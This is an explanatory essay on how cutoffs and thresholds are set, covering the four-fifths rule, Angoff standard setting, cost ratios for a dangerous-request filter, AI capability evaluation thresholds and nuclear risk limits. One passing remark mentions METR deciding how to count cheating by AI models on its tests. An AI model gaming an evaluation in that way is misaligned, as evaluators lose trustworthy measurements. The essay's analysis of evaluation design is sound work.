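Computer scientists have turned the four-fifths rule into a fairness test for algorithms. Their "disparate impact" metric divides the rate of favourable decisions for a minority by the rate for the majority, and a result of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this misrepresents the law. In court, a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges give more weight to significance tests, the right comparison population depends on the case, and an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity.

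Watkins and colleagues also show that the metric differs from the rule it came from. The EEOC compares each group with the group with the highest rate, while the metric always compares the minority with the majority. If an employer hires 45 per cent of majority applicants and 60 per cent of minority applicants, the EEOC's ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which indicates adverse impact against the majority. The metric is 60/45 = 1.33, which doesn't indicate any adverse impact.

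The metric also reduces several groups to two. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black, 48 per cent of Hispanic and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. If the three minority groups were equally large, an analyst who merged them would get a single rate of 48 per cent and a ratio of 0.80, and could not see which group fared worst.

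The practice continues despite these objections. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with the EEOC's explanation. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) grants that the rule is intuitively appealing and arithmetically straightforward, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The ratio may still be worth calculating, since a large gap between groups is a good reason to examine an algorithm more closely. But an auditor who wants to use 0.8 to separate fair algorithms from unfair ones has to justify that number, because the agencies chose it for a different purpose.

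### What a cutoff discards

The Hispanic applicants' rate of 48 per cent gave a ratio of exactly 0.80, which the EEOC does not count as adverse impact. At 47 per cent the ratio would have been 0.78 and the verdict would have changed. A rate of 30 per cent, with a ratio of 0.50, leads to the same verdict as 47 per cent. With any cutoff, nearly equal cases on either side of it get different verdicts, and very different cases on the same side get the same one.

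A cutoff can discard much of the information in a score. Suppose applicants' test scores follow a bell curve and later job performance rises linearly with them. If an analyst replaces each score with "above average" or "below average", the correlation with performance falls to √(2/π), or about 80 per cent, of its former value. The share of the variation in performance that the scores explain is the square of the correlation, so it falls by about 36 per cent. With a cutoff that only one applicant in ten reaches, that share falls by about two-thirds.

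One reply is that some decisions, such as whether to release the assistant, are yes or no. The answer has to change somewhere on the scale, and cases on either side of that point will be treated differently even if they are close. This is right, but it only justifies using the cutoff to make the decision. The company can release an assistant with an error rate of 0.9 per cent, refuse one with 1.1 per cent, and still publish both figures. It should also track progress with the figures rather than the verdicts, since an improvement from 9 per cent to 2 per cent wouldn't change the verdict.

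Many decisions also have more than two options. If an assistant narrowly misses the limit, the company could release it only to pharmacists or test it again. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 leads to an inquiry, so the abrupt change at 0.8 is much less serious than it would be if the ratio alone determined who had broken the law.

Discarding information can be sensible if the information is poor. The EEOC warns that evidence that justifies using a selection procedure on a pass/fail basis may not justify using it to rank applicants. A fire brigade might know that recruits who can't carry 40 kilograms struggle in the job, but not whether those who can carry 70 do the job better than those who can carry 60. A pass mark of 40 kilograms uses only the part of the scale for which the brigade has evidence.

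### When a strength may make up for a weakness

Most evaluations have several criteria, and the results may conflict. Suppose a company has to choose between two systems, which it scores from 0 to 100 on accuracy and on safety:

| | Accuracy | Safety | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96 | 74 | 85 | 74 |
| System B | 84 | 82 | 83 | 82 |

If the company uses the average, it will choose A. If it requires at least 80 on each criterion, it must reject A and can accept B. Heidrich and colleagues call averaging a compensatory rule, because a strength can offset a weakness. Separate minimums don't allow this, and neither does a worst-case rule, which uses only the lowest score.

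An average determines how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. A is 12 points better than B on accuracy and 8 points worse on safety, and with equal weights a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of safety. If safety has a share *w* of the total weight, A leads by 12(1 − *w*) − 8*w* = 12 − 20*w* points, so B wins once safety has more than 60 per cent of the weight.

How much a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another also depends on the scales. If every system on the market scores between 70 and 90 on safety, the company might stretch that range to run from 0 to 100. A's 74 then becomes 20 and B's 82 becomes 60. The averages are now 58 for A and 72 for B, so B wins, although neither system has changed.

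Some rules penalise a low score without letting it determine the overall result. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, compare several ways to combine four scores for how well an organisation uses information about cyber attackers. They take an organisation with scores of 85, 70, 60 and 90 and give the scores different weights. They then lower the integration score, which concerns whether the information gets into the organisation's security work, from 60 to 20.

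| Rule | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 76.5 | 66.5 | 13 per cent |
| Geometric mean (multiplies the scores) | 75.6 | 57.4 | 24 per cent |
| Harmonic mean (averages their reciprocals) | 74.7 | 46.0 | 38 per cent |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 | 67 per cent |

Strada and Cimato choose the geometric mean because it penalises a weak score more than the arithmetic mean does, but less than the harmonic mean or the minimum. System A still beats system B, however, by 84.3 to 83.0 on the geometric mean and by 83.6 to 83.0 on the harmonic mean. A company that considers A's safety score of 74 unacceptable needs to set a minimum safety score.

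Strada and Cimato also generated 100,000 random sets of scores and compared them in pairs. Switching from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean reversed the order of about 11 per cent of pairs, and switching to the minimum reversed about 18 per cent. Raising the weight of one of the four scores from 15 to 45 per cent reversed about 19 per cent. Real organisations that score well on one criterion probably often score well on the others, so their order would change less often.

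Whether a strength may compensate for a weakness depends on what the scores measure. Compensation makes sense when both qualities benefit the same people and those people would accept the trade, as when a patient would gladly wait a little longer for a clearer answer. A strength can't compensate if it is useless without the weak part, as a better engine is in a car whose brakes fail. Compensation is also hard to defend when some people benefit and others are harmed. If A's accuracy helps students with their homework but its lower safety score means that it helps more poisoners, the poisoners' victims get no benefit from the accuracy.

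Hiring law contains a similar conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 men and 40 women pass a written test. Interviewers then choose half of those men and three-quarters of those women, so the employer hires 30 of each. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates on the test is 0.67, but the overall hiring rates are equal, so under the guidelines the agencies usually look no further. The interviewers' choices do not help the women who failed the test, however, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence for an employer whose test disproportionately screens out one group and is not related to the job.

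Separate minimums have drawbacks too. With a minimum of 80 on each of two criteria, a system that scores 99 and 79 fails while one that scores 80 and 80 passes. Each added minimum also gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. A reasonable compromise is to set minimums for the few qualities where high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one, and then average the remaining scores of the systems that pass.

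Even then, the score that has to reach the minimum may be an average. Heidrich and colleagues point out that a limit on complexity could apply to the average of all the functions in a program or to the worst one. An assistant with 10 errors in 1,000 answers meets the 1 per cent limit, but if all 10 errors were among the 50 answers about children's doses, it got a fifth of those wrong. A company that would not accept this needs a separate limit for children's doses, and enough questions about them to check whether the assistant meets it.

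## Setting a cutoff by expert judgement or from the costs of error

A company that wants a separate limit for errors about children's doses still has to choose the number. Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), cites histories that trace such standards back more than 2,000 years. To choose a pass mark, examiners can ask experts how a barely competent person would perform, or work out at which cutoff wrong decisions would do the least harm.

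### Asking experts about a barely competent candidate

William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described the best-known method of setting a cutoff by expert judgement in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. Zieky and Perie explain how to run it in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. The judges first agree on what someone on the borderline of competence knows and can do. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a person would answer correctly. Judges who find this hard can imagine 100 borderline candidates and guess how many would get the question right. The judges with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and any judge may then revise their estimate. The organisers add up each judge's probabilities and average the totals.

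Suppose three judges do this for a test of four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Judge 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Judge 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The judges' totals average 2.5, so the cutoff is 2.5 out of 4. Nobody can score half an item, so in practice a candidate needs 3. Each judge's total alone would also require a 3, so their disagreement makes no difference here. On a 100-item test with the same pattern of estimates, their cutoffs would be 60, 55 and 72.5, and many candidates might score between 55 and 72.5.

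The sum of the probabilities is the score that a borderline candidate would get on average. The method therefore allows for hard questions, which a flat rule such as "70 per cent correct" does not. But a hard question lowers the cutoff even if it tests something vital. If item 4 is about a fatal overdose, it still adds only a third of a point to the cutoff, and a candidate who gets it wrong can pass on the other three. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object on principle to basing the cutoff on difficulty. They would have judges estimate how important it is for candidates to know the material, not how difficult a subgroup of candidates finds it.

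### Using people whose competence is already known

The contrasting-groups method starts from real candidates. Judges who know the candidates' work, but not their test scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified. The organisers then look for the score at which the balance between the two groups tips. Suppose supervisors sort 120 trainee pharmacists who have taken a test marked out of 100:

| Score | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
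|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 7 | 17 | 29 per cent |
| 60–64 | 12 | 12 | 50 per cent |
| 65–69 | 16 | 8 | 67 per cent |
| 70–74 | 18 | 6 | 75 per cent |
| 75–79 | 22 | 2 | 92 per cent |

An obvious cutoff is between 60 and 64, where a trainee is as likely to be qualified as not. Real data are usually less regular, so analysts smooth the percentages first. Zieky and Perie suggest fixing the smoothing method in advance so that nobody can accuse the analysts of choosing it to get a particular cutoff.

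Judging a trainee one has supervised for a year is more familiar work than guessing how an imaginary trainee would answer a test item. These judgements also let the organisers estimate how many wrong decisions of each kind a cutoff will produce, which Zieky and Perie consider unique to this method. However, it is difficult to find enough well-informed judges, and the judges may respond to qualities the test does not measure, such as punctuality. The method also still depends on a standard, because each supervisor already has one in mind when she calls a trainee qualified.

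### Glass's objection

The educational statistician Gene Glass thought that all such methods produce arbitrary numbers. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph that became a much-debated journal article in 1978, he recalled colleagues who set pass marks by temperament. One always required two-thirds of the items to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", while another required 90 per cent to show respect for excellence. Neither considered how hard the items were. In a New Jersey assessment, pupils averaged 86 per cent on addition sums set out vertically and 46 per cent on sums set out horizontally, so the same pass mark could be much harder to reach if the sums were laid out differently.

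Angoff's method deals with that complaint, since the judges look at each item. Glass also made a deeper objection, that "minimal competence" does not refer to anything, because skill runs in a continuum from none to excellence. One can find successful parents who read less well than any reading level proposed as the minimum for a successful parent. Glass compared the idea to the "minimal lethal dose", a dose just large enough to kill an animal of a given species. The pharmacologist J. W. Trevan had attacked that concept in 1927 because no such dose exists.

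He also thought that deriving a cutoff from its consequences only moves the arbitrary choice to a different step. In one experiment, James Block taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-grade pupils and brought different groups to 65, 75, 85 or 95 per cent mastery. Block concluded that the 95 per cent group learned most and the 85 per cent group liked algebra best. Someone choosing between 85 and 95 per cent must still decide how much learning to give up for enjoyment, which the data cannot settle.

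Glass advised judging change instead of absolute levels. People can agree that an improvement is good and a decline bad, even when they can't agree on what level is good enough. He illustrated the danger of absolute levels with a Florida school district that replaced one cutoff for "mentally retarded", an IQ below 75, with a new definition that required a pupil to fall below several cutoffs at once. Hardly any pupils met the new definition, and in September 1975 those who no longer qualified arrived in ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month the district went back to the old definition. Glass thought the district should have reduced the share of pupils in special classes from 10 per cent to 8 or 7, seen what happened, and gone on from there.

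### Reasoned without being derived

Many researchers replied that a judgement can be reasoned even if nobody can derive it. A cutoff is always arbitrary in the sense that a different number was possible, but there can still be good reasons for the number chosen. Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, an article on bar exams, give the example of the body mass index. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health adopted new cutoffs that newly classified almost 30 million Americans as overweight. A committee chose those numbers, but clinical research supported their general location.

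Toxicology, Trevan's field, supports this reply better than it supports Glass. Toxicologists gave up the minimal lethal dose, but they replaced it with a very useful convention, the dose that kills half the animals. METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the same kind of figure. Neither requires a sharp boundary in nature. But both are only measurements, and deciding how much of a poison to allow in food takes a further judgement.

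It is also not always possible to avoid setting a cutoff. A state that licenses pharmacists must accept some applicants and reject others, and if it has no pass mark, it has in effect set one of zero. Michael Scriven similarly told Glass in conversation that having no standards does more harm than having arbitrary ones. Glass replied that having nothing may be safer than having "an arbitrary something". His reply seems right when the decision is optional, as when a school labels children it could simply go on teaching, but it is much less convincing for licences or the release of an AI system. Glass himself conceded that judging by change still requires a cutoff, since someone must decide how large a decline calls for action.

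### Kane's account of validation

The psychometrician Michael Kane gave the most influential answer to how a cutoff can be checked if no cutoff is the true one. His *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994) separates two assumptions behind a pass mark. The first is that the score corresponds to a certain standard of performance, and the second is that this standard is appropriate for the decision. Kane explains in *The Bar Examiner* that the performance standard describes the required competence in words, while the passing score is a number on a test. A panel can get either wrong. It might ask new pharmacists for a specialist's knowledge, or it might describe the right level of knowledge but misjudge how people at that level would score.

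Kane and Kane list three kinds of evidence for a pass mark. Procedural evidence concerns whether the organisers chose qualified judges, trained them and followed a sensible method. Internal evidence concerns consistency between judges and across tasks. External evidence comes from comparison with other methods, past results and common sense about what is reasonable. None of these shows that a pass mark is accurate, but Kane and Kane would judge it by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, not by its accuracy. A bar exam, for example, should protect clients from incompetent lawyers without excluding so many competent ones that people can't afford legal help.

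Data can narrow the choice of pass mark. Kane and Kane compare a pass mark to the dose of a medicine. If patients feel no effect below about 30 units and the full effect just above 30, the dose should be a little over 30. If the effect builds gradually from 10 units to 50, a dose of 30 to 40 units or more may be reasonable, and the choice depends on side effects and price. If the effect rises in almost a straight line, the data hardly help in choosing a dose. They think licensing exams usually resemble this last case. So research can often show that a pass mark is much too high or low, but rarely that 62 is better than 64.

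### How far methods and panels disagree

Glass relied heavily on a 1976 experiment by Barbara Andrews and James Hecht, in which the same eight judges set a standard for a 180-item certification exam by two methods. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and the candidate is assumed to guess among the rest. In Ebel's, they sort the items by difficulty and relevance and estimate the percentage of each group that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Ebel's method gave a cutoff of 69 per cent and Nedelsky's gave 46. Using rough assumptions about the scores, Glass calculated that 7 per cent of candidates would pass with Ebel's cutoff and 63 per cent with Nedelsky's.

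Part of that gap probably arises because Nedelsky's method can give an item with four possible answers only a value of ¼, ⅓, ½ or 1, depending on how many answers remain. A judge who thinks that three-quarters of borderline candidates would get the item right must choose ½ or 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence against Nedelsky's method than against judgement in general.

Still, more recent comparisons also find large differences. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (2025) compares four methods on one clinical skills assessment. Their cutoffs varied over a range of 20.2 per cent, wider than in earlier similar studies. The Angoff cutoff would have passed most of a previous cohort, but it allowed students to pass without correctly performing steps essential for patient safety, much as Burr and colleagues' objection would suggest.

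Methods can agree for one group and not for another. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* (2016) compares the Angoff method with methods based on candidates whom examiners rated as borderline. For senior doctors in training, the overall pass marks were 57 and 53 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. For junior ones, the Angoff pass mark was significantly lower at every station of the exam. Perhaps the judges estimated less accurately what a barely competent beginner can do.

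Panels that use the same method often agree more closely. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* (2024) reports that two panels from independent Swedish dental schools gave similar ratings to the items of a licensing exam for foreign-trained dentists. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026), the cutoff was 64.67 per cent from teachers and 64.48 per cent from a set of language models. Both cutoffs passed the same 52 of 73 students. The Cohen method, which ties the pass mark to the scores of the best students, gave a cutoff of 68.20 per cent and failed five more students.

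Such agreement is reassuring about the procedure, but it does not show that the cutoff is right. The language models may have learned from the same textbooks and exam guides as the teachers, and would then repeat any mistake the teachers share. Procedures can also vary under the same method name. Most of the medical schools in *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (2018) used the Angoff method, but they differed in whether judges practised together beforehand, saw the correct answers or discussed their ratings, and in how they turned the result into a pass mark.

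Each judge's own estimates are also somewhat inconsistent. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (2023) compares judges' estimates with probabilities from a statistical model of the test, and finds errors of 0.10 to 0.14. A judge might estimate 0.7, for example, where the model gives 0.6. Summing the estimates over a long test partly cancels these errors, and adding judges also helps. A simulation in *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) suggests using at least 15 judges for a test of 80 items or more, and about 30 for a test of 10.

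The spread between judges gives some idea of how much the cutoff depends on which judges were chosen. In the four-item example, the standard deviation of the three totals is 0.36. Ricker, in a review of the Angoff method, treats that figure as the standard error of the cutoff, although the usual formula for an average would divide it by √3 and give 0.21. On a 100-item test, these would be 9 and 5 points. Ricker describes this as uncertainty about where the "true" cutoff lies. Zieky and Perie deny that a true cutoff exists, even for perfect judges with a perfect method. Their view is more plausible, and it means the figure only shows how far another panel of similar people might differ. A very large panel could make the figure tiny and still set the cutoff too high.

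For that reason, Zieky and Perie want judges to see real results between rounds, such as how many candidates would pass. Judges' ideas of what people should be able to do already depend on what they think people can do. For example, nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because nobody can. Some people fear that showing judges real results contaminates an absolute standard, but it is better for judges to have good information about what people can do than to guess.

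### The rule for costs

Expert panels also have to choose what share of borderline candidates should fail, which their estimates do not settle. If the cutoff is the average score of a borderline candidate, about half of such candidates will fail. Leo Nedelsky's method, published in 1954, makes this share adjustable with a constant, *k*. Setting *k* at −1, 0, 1 or 2 fails about 16, 50, 84 or 98 per cent of borderline candidates. The right value depends on whether it is worse to fail someone who deserves to pass or to pass someone who deserves to fail, and in licensing airline pilots the second mistake is much worse.

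A test gives a false positive when it detects something that isn't there, and a false negative when it misses something that is. Which errors count as false positives depends on what the test is meant to detect. If an exam is meant to detect competence, passing an incompetent candidate is a false positive. If a filter is meant to detect dangerous requests, blocking a harmless request is a false positive, and letting a dangerous one through is a false negative.

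Suppose the medicines assistant has such a filter, which estimates the probability *p* that a request is dangerous. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the assistant blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it answers, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is better when

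*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a dangerous request is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Twenty requests that each have a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous include, on average, one from a poisoner and 19 from people like the frightened parent. Blocking all twenty would wrong those 19 people, which by assumption is as bad as helping the one poisoner by answering them all.

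Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody needs to put a price on either mistake. The threshold changes a good deal with the ratio:

| How bad a missed dangerous request is, compared with a blocked harmless one | Block above |
|---|---|
| A third as bad | 75 per cent |
| Equally bad | 50 per cent |
| 4 times as bad | 20 per cent |
| 19 times as bad | 5 per cent |
| 99 times as bad | 1 per cent |
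| 999 times as bad | 0.1 per cent |

By the same rule, the cutoff between 60 and 64 for the trainee pharmacists is right only if both mistakes are equally serious. If licensing an unqualified pharmacist is twice as bad as turning away a qualified one, two-thirds of the trainees scoring at the cutoff should be qualified, which raises the cutoff to between 65 and 69. If it is three times as bad, the share should be three-quarters, and the cutoff rises to between 70 and 74.

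Few people know how bad they consider a wrong pass relative to a wrong fail, but Zieky and Perie describe a way to find out. They ask the person to imagine 100 candidates, 50 qualified and 50 not, whom she must pass or fail together. If she would fail them, they ask about 70 qualified and 30 not, then perhaps 60 and 40, and keep adjusting the mix until she can't decide. If she stops at 67 qualified, she considers a wrong pass about twice as bad as a wrong fail.

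Doctors have long used the rule to decide when to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of illness is below the lower threshold and treat at once if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. The company could do the same with human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer is always right, and the delay and expense of a review are a fifth as bad as blocking a harmless request. With the ratio of 19, the assistant should answer if the probability of danger is below about 1 per cent (0.2/19), block if it is above 80 per cent, and send everything else to the reviewer. The middle range would shrink if reviewers made mistakes or if reviews were slower or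 more expensive.

The rule works only if the probabilities are correct for the requests people actually send. Developers may have trained the filter on a collection in which one request in five is dangerous, while in use it is one in 1,000. A request with a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous in the collection then has only about a 0.4 per cent chance in use. A true probability of 5 per cent corresponds to an uncorrected figure of about 93 per cent, so a company that applied the table's threshold to the uncorrected figure would block a large number of harmless requests.

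Glass knew the cost rule but objected that the ratio also comes from judgement and varies with who assigns it. The company, the frightened parent and the poisoner's victim would indeed give very different ratios. But a ratio is easier to argue about than a bare cutoff, because people can say what they think each mistake does and to whom. They can also check whether their disagreement matters. Ratios of 9 and 99 give thresholds of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and if hardly any requests fall between those two levels, the two sides can leave the dispute unsettled.

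### The Youden index

Analysts who want to avoid choosing a ratio often pick the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. The index is the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches (its sensitivity) plus the share of harmless requests that it lets through (its specificity), minus 1. It looks neutral because it gives both shares the same weight.

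Equal weights for two shares are not equal weights for two mistakes, however. If a fraction *π* of requests is dangerous, the expected cost per request is

*π* × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP.

Maximising the Youden index is guaranteed to minimise this cost only if *π* × C_FN equals (1 − *π*) × C_FP, which means that a false negative is (1 − *π*)/*π* times as bad as a false positive. This ratio is 4 if one request in five is dangerous and 999 if one in 1,000 is. An analyst who uses the index therefore chooses a ratio without realising it, and that ratio changes whenever the share of dangerous requests does.

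The two versions of the assistant show the effect. Version A refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests and answered 98 per cent of the harmless ones, so its index is 0.88. Version B refused 98 per cent and answered 85 per cent, so its index is 0.83. An analyst using the index would therefore pick A in all of the following cases. If a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, A's 20 harmful answers and 16 needless refusals in the test cost 20 × 19 + 16 = 396, while B's 4 and 120 cost only 196, so B is better. In ordinary use, with one harmful request in 1,000, A is much the better choice at the same ratio, and B becomes better only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,600 times as bad.

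### Whether scientists should weigh the errors

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't stick to the facts and leave others to set cutoffs based on the costs of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He concluded that value judgements are part of science because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is.

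In a 1956 reply, Richard Jeffrey rejected the premise that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that probability. He added that a scientist could not choose one right level of evidence, because the same hypothesis serves many purposes. For example, people may need to be surer that a vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals.

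This advice is attractive for evaluators because it lets each user of a result apply their own values. If a filter gives a request an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, a company with a ratio of 19 will block it, and a publisher of pharmacology textbooks with a ratio of 4 will answer it. Rudner had anticipated this advice and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 8 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8 per cent. Jeffrey could reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a further claim about it, and on this narrow point he seems to be right.

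Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Even a scientist who reports only a probability has to make many decisions to produce it. Douglas's main example is a set of studies in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for liver cancer. Pathologists who later re-examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify the doubtful slides before the numbers reach a statistician. A pathologist who calls them all cancerous will produce more false positives and perhaps needlessly strict regulation, while one who calls them all harmless will produce more false negatives and perhaps more illness.

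A follower of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists for a probability for each slide. That would help, but the researchers also had to choose the strain of rat, the doses and the method of analysis, and nobody can attach probabilities to every such choice. The pharmacists who marked the assistant's answers also had to make such choices, as did METR when it decided how to count cheating. METR published its result under three rules, which is about as close to Jeffrey's ideal as an evaluator can usually get.

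Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. A pharmacist may mark doubtful answers as wrong because a mistake about a dose could kill someone, but the company's hope to launch in spring is no reason to mark an answer as right.

### Agreeing on the threshold before the test

Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities face both kinds of error. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who design cybersecurity tests, point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability may lead to a risky release. One that is too strict may hold back useful models needlessly, and people may then stop trusting it and ignore it when a real danger appears. This loss of trust is an easily forgotten part of the harm from false positives.

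Gekker and colleagues' main advice on thresholds is to agree on them during the design phase. Evaluators should first establish what decision the test will inform, then who might do harm and how, then which capabilities would make a critical difference to such a person, and finally what level of each capability is dangerous. The threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and clearly connected to the threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has passed it. Experts may well argue about where to set it, but Gekker and colleagues think such arguments do far less damage at the design stage than after the results are in.

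In Gekker and colleagues' running example, a government is worried that software developers at power plants or similar sites might attack them from inside with an AI system's help. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold at which the system can write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10 per cent of the time. They explain how to adapt this threshold to the security products that such sites use, but not why it should be 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts without being caught would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10 per cent for an attacker who gets only one attempt. Evaluators should justify the threshold with reasoning of this kind, or with a view about the costs of the two errors, and write the justification down at the design stage. Deriving such a threshold from an acceptable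 level of harm is a separate problem.

Nedelsky gave teachers similar advice in 1954. He wrote that they should settle *k* before they compute the cutoff, and certainly before they know the students' scores. Someone who has seen the scores knows who will pass under each value of *k*, and may choose the value for that reason. Likewise, a developer who has seen a new model's results may choose a threshold based on whether the model would pass.

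Evaluators can follow this advice and still show judges real results, as Zieky and Perie want, if they run the test on older models, and on human experts if they can afford it, before choosing the threshold. The results would show whether the test is far too easy or too hard, and whether models had already reached a 10 per cent success rate two years ago, without revealing how the new model will do.

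## Setting a safety threshold from an acceptable level of risk

Gekker and colleagues did not explain why a system that helps insiders attack power plants becomes dangerous at a success rate of 10 per cent. A government could derive such a number if it first decided how much risk to accept. Suppose an insider attempts an attack once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed without AI. The government decides that AI may add at most one successful attack per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. If AI help raises the success rate to *p*, it adds 0.05 × (*p* − 0.01) successful attacks a year. This is within the limit if *p* is at most 3 per cent, so a threshold of 10 per cent would be too high. A government that accepted one added successful attack per 200 years would get a threshold of 11 per cent.

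The limit of one added attack in 1,000 years is a risk threshold, because it is defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. The 3 per cent figure is a capability threshold, because it is defined by what the system can do. To derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold, the government had to estimate how many insiders will attempt an attack and how often they succeed without help. It also has to assume that people who succeed in a test would succeed at a real plant.

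### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Some industries have stated acceptable risk in numbers for decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in the UK, uses an upper and a lower level for each kind of risk. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the guide for its inspectors, includes these:

| Risk per year | Upper level | Lower level |
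|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from activities on the site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, from activities on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of any one person, from radiation accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Radiation accidents at the site that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one is "broadly acceptable". The first three rows concern a single person. For people off the site, inspectors consider the hypothetical person at greatest risk. The last row covers deaths years later from low doses, but only over a period of 100 years and within the UK.

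*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives ONR's risk levels for the public per plant-year. But ONR's own text gives them per calendar year and adds up the risk from every facility on a site, so two reactors on the same site share one limit.

Between the two levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The traditional test requires the operator to adopt every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a new pump would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million over the life of the plant. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but under the traditional test the operator might still have to install it, since a ratio of three to one may not be grossly disproportionate.

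Neither level has legal force of its own or determines by itself whether a plant may operate. The legal duty to reduce risk continues below the lower level, although inspectors stop asking for improvements there. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, allows an old plant whose risk is above the upper level to keep running only if the operator can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible, and otherwise consider shutting the plant.

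ONR also limits how far operators can justify a short-lived risk by averaging it over a year. If a month of repairs exposes a neighbour to a risk of death that would amount to 1 in 1,000 over a full year, it adds about 1 in 12,000 to that year's total, which is under the upper level. ONR does not accept the short duration as the only argument for such a risk. Inspectors should look for engineering and administrative protection in proportion to the risk during the repairs.

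Aviation's best-known figure looks far stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation engineers usually explain this number using the accident record. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which allows one accident from system faults per ten million flight-hours. Dividing that allowance equally among an assumed 100 or so possible catastrophic failures gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

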